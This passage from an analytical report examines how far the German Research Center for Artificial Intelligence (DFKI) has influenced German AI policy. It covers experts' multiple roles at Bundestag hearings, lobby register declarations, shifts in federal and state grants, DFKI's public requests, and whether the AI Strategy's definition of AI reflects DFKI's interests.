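Burchardt also hoped that German researchers could compete with the United States and China by developing AI that needed less data, was more transparent and relied more on explicit knowledge. This was close to DFKI's programme. He presented it as his scientific opinion, and there is no reason to doubt that he meant it, since an institute hires people who believe in its kind of research and rarely has to tell them what to say.

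Burchardt came closest to acknowledging a conflict when discussing the Greens' wish for the commission to meet in public. He preferred to hold some meetings in private, partly so that he could speak as a scientist without his boss seeing it on television. Closed meetings protect an expert from an employer, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the expert is promoting the employer's interests. Burchardt lost that protection in November 2019, when Krüger, a fellow member of the commission, became his boss.

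It is even harder to say whom an expert speaks for when he has several posts. On 15 May 2024 the Bundestag's research committee held a hearing on a CDU/CSU motion to strengthen AI in Germany. The committee listed nobody for DFKI and listed Kristian Kersting as a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to DFKI's *Kristian Kersting appointed AAAI Fellow*, he also headed DFKI's department for the foundations of AI systems in Darmstadt and had founded the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, hessian.AI. That announcement is undated, but it calls DFKI's Darmstadt operation a laboratory, and DFKI was listing it as a full site by January 2025, so Kersting very probably held the DFKI post when he spoke to the committee.

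He called for a national strategy for AI computing infrastructure, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024). With help from the research ministry, hessian.AI had built a computer with about 700 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and he compared this with 10,000 at Meta. In his view, AI researchers should not have to compete with weather forecasters for time on Germany's supercomputers, and the usual grant applications took too long for a fast-moving field. He told the committee that he had invested in Aleph Alpha, which he said had had to pay for its own computers. His opening statement mentioned hessian.AI but not DFKI.

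More public computing power could have helped the university, hessian.AI, DFKI and Aleph Alpha, so it is unclear from his request which of them, if any, he was speaking for. He may just have thought Germany needed the machines. Other experts at the hearing had different ideas about how to provide them. Wolfgang Nagel, a director of the university centre ScaDS.AI, wanted several medium-sized computers instead of one costing €450 million. Boris Hollas, a computer scientist from Dresden, thought commercial cloud providers would serve companies better than research institutes could.

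At the hearing, Katharina Morik of the Lamarr Institute included DFKI when she described how the AI competence centres train companies and their apprentices. She urged the committee to build on the centres' success, which supported DFKI's case as well as anything in Kersting's opening statement. Counting DFKI's witnesses from the Bundestag's lists would include Kellermann, a professor at another institution who spoke about employment statistics, but miss Kersting, who heads a DFKI department and asked for public investment in his field.

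## DFKI's lobbying and the evidence of its influence

DFKI also lobbies the federal government, and since 2022 it has had to declare this. Germany's lobby register law defines lobbying as contacting the Bundestag or the federal government to influence their decisions, directly or indirectly, and requires organisations that do this regularly to register. A research institute that asks a ministry for a new funding programme is therefore lobbying.

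The law leaves out much of what DFKI's people do in politics. Experts who answer a request for information or give evidence at a public hearing don't have to register, so Christian Kellermann's appearance before the Digital Committee would not require registration. The federal register also doesn't cover contact with state governments, which supply a growing share of DFKI's funding. Organisations don't have to list their meetings, so outsiders can't look up whom a DFKI professor met or what they discussed.

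### A tenth of a post

DFKI declared between €10,001 and €20,000 of lobbying spending for 2025 and one tenth of a full-time post, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister. The staff time amounts to about half a day a week, shared by seven people: Krüger, Ditzer, Wahlster and the professors Andreas Dengel, Frank Kirchner, Philipp Slusallek and Daniel Sonntag. Even €20,000 is about 0.02 percent of DFKI's total output. DFKI named no law or regulation that it wanted to change.

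For 2023, DFKI had declared more spending, between €20,001 and €30,000, but only one employee who lobbied, its former chief executive Wahlster. The increase from one name to seven is probably weak evidence of how much DFKI lobbies, because the register's form changed in between. Registrants used to list employees who lobbied and now list everyone entrusted with the task, including managing directors.

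DFKI also says in its entry that it is in reliable contact with the federal ministries "at all levels". Half a day a week seems very little for that. DFKI presumably counts most of these contacts as reporting rather than lobbying, which is defensible because the research ministry supervises it and expects reports. But a professor who briefs an official on the state of robotics may well mention what German robotics lacks, and DFKI decides how much of that conversation to declare.

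It also belongs to 65 associations and networks, up from 48 in the 2023 entry. Some, such as the Japanese Garden in Kaiserslautern, have nothing to do with AI policy. Others are more relevant, including the information technology committee of the standards body DIN and the European robotics association euRobotics. DFKI's declared spending does not show what such groups do on behalf of their members.

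### Less federal money, more from the states

If DFKI's contacts brought in money reliably, its federal grants should have held up well. They fell in both years after 2023.

| Grants to DFKI, € million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ministry | 28.7 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Economics ministry | 19.0 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Six host states together | 11.0 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| European Commission | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
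| All declared public grants | 78.4 | 73.3 | 70.9 |

The economics ministry cut its grants to DFKI by more than half. More than half of that fall already appears in the Bundestag Lobbyregister figures for 2024, so the reshuffle of ministries in May 2025 explains little of it. The environment and research ministries, which took over climate and space policy from the economics ministry, also gave DFKI less in 2025, so the money did not simply move with those duties.

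A more likely reason is that old projects ended faster than new ones began. In the 2010s, the economics ministry's technology programmes typically ran for three to six years, with budgets of about €40 million to €50 million each. An institute with several projects in one programme can lose millions when that programme ends. DFKI gives no reasons in its entries, so this is a guess.

Most of the increase from the states came in 2025, when Saarland raised its grant from €1.2 million to €3.2 million and Rhineland-Palatinate from €1.2 million to €3.1 million. The €22 million arrangement probably accounts for some of this increase. Berlin signed the declaration behind that arrangement but is not listed among DFKI's public funders in any of the three years. It may have paid in another way or not paid at all.

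Corporate gifts are far smaller by comparison. DFKI's Bundestag Lobbyregister entry for 2023 lists between €110,001 and €120,000 from Google and between €20,001 and €30,000 from Intel. In 2024 Intel gave almost €300,000 and Google about €250,000, both for basic research. For 2025 DFKI named only Intel, which gave more than €330,000. Google could also have made a small gift, because organisations now have to name only donors who supply more than a tenth of the total.

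### What DFKI has asked for in public

DFKI's leaders have been much more specific in public than in the register. On 17 March 2021, Krüger answered journalists' questions alongside Kristian Kersting and Matthias Bethge, the director of the Tübingen AI Center. According to the transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz – Stand der Forschung und Förderung in Deutschland* (2021), he praised Germany's AI funding as among the best in Europe. He acknowledged that DFKI depended heavily on it and had benefited a great deal from the AI Strategy, but complained that the government did too little for Europe.

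In particular, he wanted official support for two research networks. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, which DFKI had helped to found, covers all kinds of AI. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which Bethge co-founded, concentrates on machine learning. Both aimed to keep talented researchers in Europe and needed political backing, so the moderator asked whether they were competitors.

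Krüger said that the two networks complemented each other and that DFKI people, including himself, were active in both. But he also argued for CLAIRE's broader approach, on the grounds that powerful AI systems would need many components besides a machine-learning core and that Europe had a long tradition of research on them. This scientific judgement also suited DFKI's interests. By his account, neither network had direct official funding at the time, so DFKI had not got what it wanted.

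He also wanted a small group of top European institutions that could attract researchers from around the world, and he opposed spreading money thinly across the continent. He thought AI specialists should run the new computing facilities, because the existing supercomputing centres approached problems differently. Kersting agreed about computing power, and said that a request for €30 million for AI infrastructure had been refused while the government found millions for quantum computers. Bethge cared more about attracting excellent people, and doubted that politicians could decide in advance which technical problems researchers should solve.

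Krüger's complaint that Franco-German cooperation on AI had produced very meagre results was followed by the most visible action, DFKI's agreement with Inria, signed in June 2026. But the governing parties had already promised a joint AI centre with France in their 2018 coalition agreement, and the AI Strategy had reduced it to a "virtual centre". Krüger was asking the government to keep its own promise. That may have helped, but DFKI had not introduced the idea into German policy.

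On regulation, his best-documented recent position is his call in January 2025 for Germany and Europe not to rely on rules alone.

### How to test a claim of influence

People who think that DFKI shaped German AI policy need four things to be true:

1. DFKI had access to the people who made the policy.
2. It wanted something definite from them.
3. The policy contained what it wanted.
4. The policy would have been different without DFKI.

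The first three points could all be true even if DFKI had changed nothing. A ministry might listen to DFKI and then do what it had always planned, which happened to be what DFKI wanted. The claim of influence therefore depends on the last point, which is by far the hardest to establish.

DFKI clearly had access to the research minister, Anja Karliczek. She visited its stand at the Cebit trade fair in June 2018 and attended its thirtieth-anniversary event on 17 October, four weeks before the government published the AI Strategy. These dates come from the Bundesregierung's *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019), an answer to questions from the Left party. But Karliczek also spoke to Fraunhofer scientists and the metalworkers' union, and her state secretaries met or telephoned Bosch, the digital industry association Bitkom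 and the academy acatech.

DFKI made some specific requests, including support for CLAIRE and putting AI specialists in charge of computing. A request for "more research on trustworthy AI" would be too vague to show DFKI's influence, since almost every institute in the field wanted that and almost every government promised it.

DFKI could also influence a debate by supplying facts. To show how ambitious the strategy's target of 100 new AI professorships was, the CDU/CSU group (2019) used DFKI's estimate that Germany had 126 at universities and 29 at universities of applied sciences, which meant the new posts would increase the total by almost two thirds. But the government had set the target the year before, so DFKI's estimate helped politicians explain it and did not lead them to adopt it.

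The Left asked the ministry which outside proposals it had adopted, wholly or partly word for word, in carrying out the strategy. The ministry replied that it had worked out the details without outsiders. It also said that it kept no complete record of contacts or submitted papers, and that the law did not require one. Outsiders therefore can't verify the ministry's denial or prove that DFKI helped work out the details.

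The Left later asked who had taken part in preparing the High-Tech Agenda and followed up on the first answer, according to the Bundesregierung's *Beteiligungsformate zur Hightech Agenda* (2026).

### The government's definition of AI

The best candidate for DFKI's influence on the wording of the AI Strategy is its definition of AI. The German Federal Government limited the strategy to "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, and divided the field into five parts:

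- **deduction systems**, which derive statements by logic and can prove that hardware or software works correctly
- **knowledge-based systems**, which model what human experts know
- **pattern analysis and recognition**, including machine learning
- **robotics**, meaning the autonomous control of robots
- **human–machine interaction**, including the analysis of language, images and gestures

This emphasis was unusual for 2018, when most of the excitement about AI concerned machine learning, which gets only part of one item here. The definition also resembles a description of DFKI, which works on robots, language and human–machine interaction and wants to combine machine learning with explicit knowledge. Such a definition makes it easier for an institute with a broad programme to argue that its work belongs in the strategy.

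But the list is older than the strategy. In April 2018 the research ministry, answering the Greens on behalf of the federal government, listed almost the same five items and called them the "established" research fields of AI (Bundesregierung 2018). That was three months before the cabinet adopted its key points for the strategy, so the later public consultation cannot have produced the list. The government changed a few words for the final version. In April it said pattern analysis also included machine learning, and by November this had become "machine learning in particular", which gave that popular field slightly more weight.

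It is not known who drafted the list for the ministry or whether that person asked DFKI for help. A civil servant would not have needed DFKI's help, because computer scientists had divided AI in roughly this way since the 1980s. The government's note that people used to call knowledge-based systems "expert systems" points to the same period, which is also when DFKI was founded. DFKI's research may resemble the definition because both grew out of the same tradition, which DFKI's founders had helped to build in Germany.

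Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) also wanted a broad approach. In *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that research funding should stay open to different methods because nobody could predict which would succeed over the next five to ten years. They wrote for a Berlin think tank and criticised German research policy for recognising the importance of machine learning too late. They weren't wholly independent of DFKI, since they cited a discussion with its deep-learning researcher Damian Borth. Still, their paper makes it likely that the strategy would have covered more than machine learning even without pressure from DFKI.

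The definition also had little visible effect on spending. Although the government described AI broadly, most of the new research money it listed was going to machine learning, the field that was advancing fastest. The programmes the research ministry listed in April 2018 included about €77 million for machine learning, compared with about €30 million for a framework contract with DFKI.

### Base funding

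The second case is evidence against strong influence. DFKI repeatedly mentions that it has no institutional base funding, which the five university centres got in 2022. If DFKI had been able to dictate research policy, one would expect it to have this funding too.

At the March 2021 briefing, Kersting said that the government had put both the competence centres and DFKI on an institutional footing, but it had done so only for the university centres.

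The framework contract makes DFKI's gain look smaller still. It was worth about €30 million and ran from January 2018 to December 2022, or about €6 million a year. Harhoff and colleagues called it institutional funding, though the government did not. The contract was due to end in the same month DFKI announced its seven-year arrangement, with up to €11 million a year from the ministry. If the new money replaced the contract, the ministry raised its longer-term support by up to about €5 million a year, less than half of the €11 million.

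Still, DFKI's lack of base funding is weaker evidence against its influence than it looks. DFKI says it has no base funding, but that doesn't show that it asked for any, and permanent public money might have brought conditions that the company or its shareholders disliked. DFKI could also have influenced the deal it got without getting the best possible one. If it had not had contacts in seven state governments, the ministry might have offered it another five-year contract instead.

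### Critics of DFKI's position

The most direct criticism of how Germany chose its AI structures came from the far-right AfD, which in 2020 proposed a large central AI campus modelled on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021), the party argued that the government had consulted people from existing research institutions, who would predictably recommend funding such institutions. The party also cited Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought Germany had failed to build large institutes for neural networks. All the other parliamentary groups voted against the motion, and the CDU/CSU replied that the government had already set up five competence centres.

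That reply did not answer the reasonable complaint about self-interest. But the government had also invited companies, trade unions, public authorities and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch to its expert forums. The argument also fits DFKI less well than the universities, because spreading money across many centres paid for five competitors whose funding is now safer than DFKI's. The AfD itself did not dispute DFKI's reputation, and described it as the largest AI research centre in the world by staff and outside funding.

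Businesses also helped to build that reputation. In September 2018 the digital industry association BVDW (2018) called for new research and competence centres that crossed regional boundaries, and named DFKI as a possible model. Such support makes DFKI's own influence harder to identify, because the government could have heard the case for DFKI from people who did not work there.

DFKI's ties to industry raise a different worry. At the 2021 briefing, a journalist asked how much private funding AI research needed and whether there was a realistic alternative to taking money from the big technology companies. Krüger said close cooperation mattered most, so that results moved quickly from basic research into use. He saw no great difference between large technology companies, smaller firms and start-ups. Kersting added that companies would also pay for open-ended research, citing the construction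 group Hochtief.

These are good reasons for working with companies, but they don't address the possibility that a company which pays for research or sits on the supervisory board might influence which questions an institute studies and what its experts recommend to ministers. The gifts from Google and Intel are too small to make DFKI dependent on either. Contract research brings in more company money, but DFKI does not have to name those clients in the lobby register.
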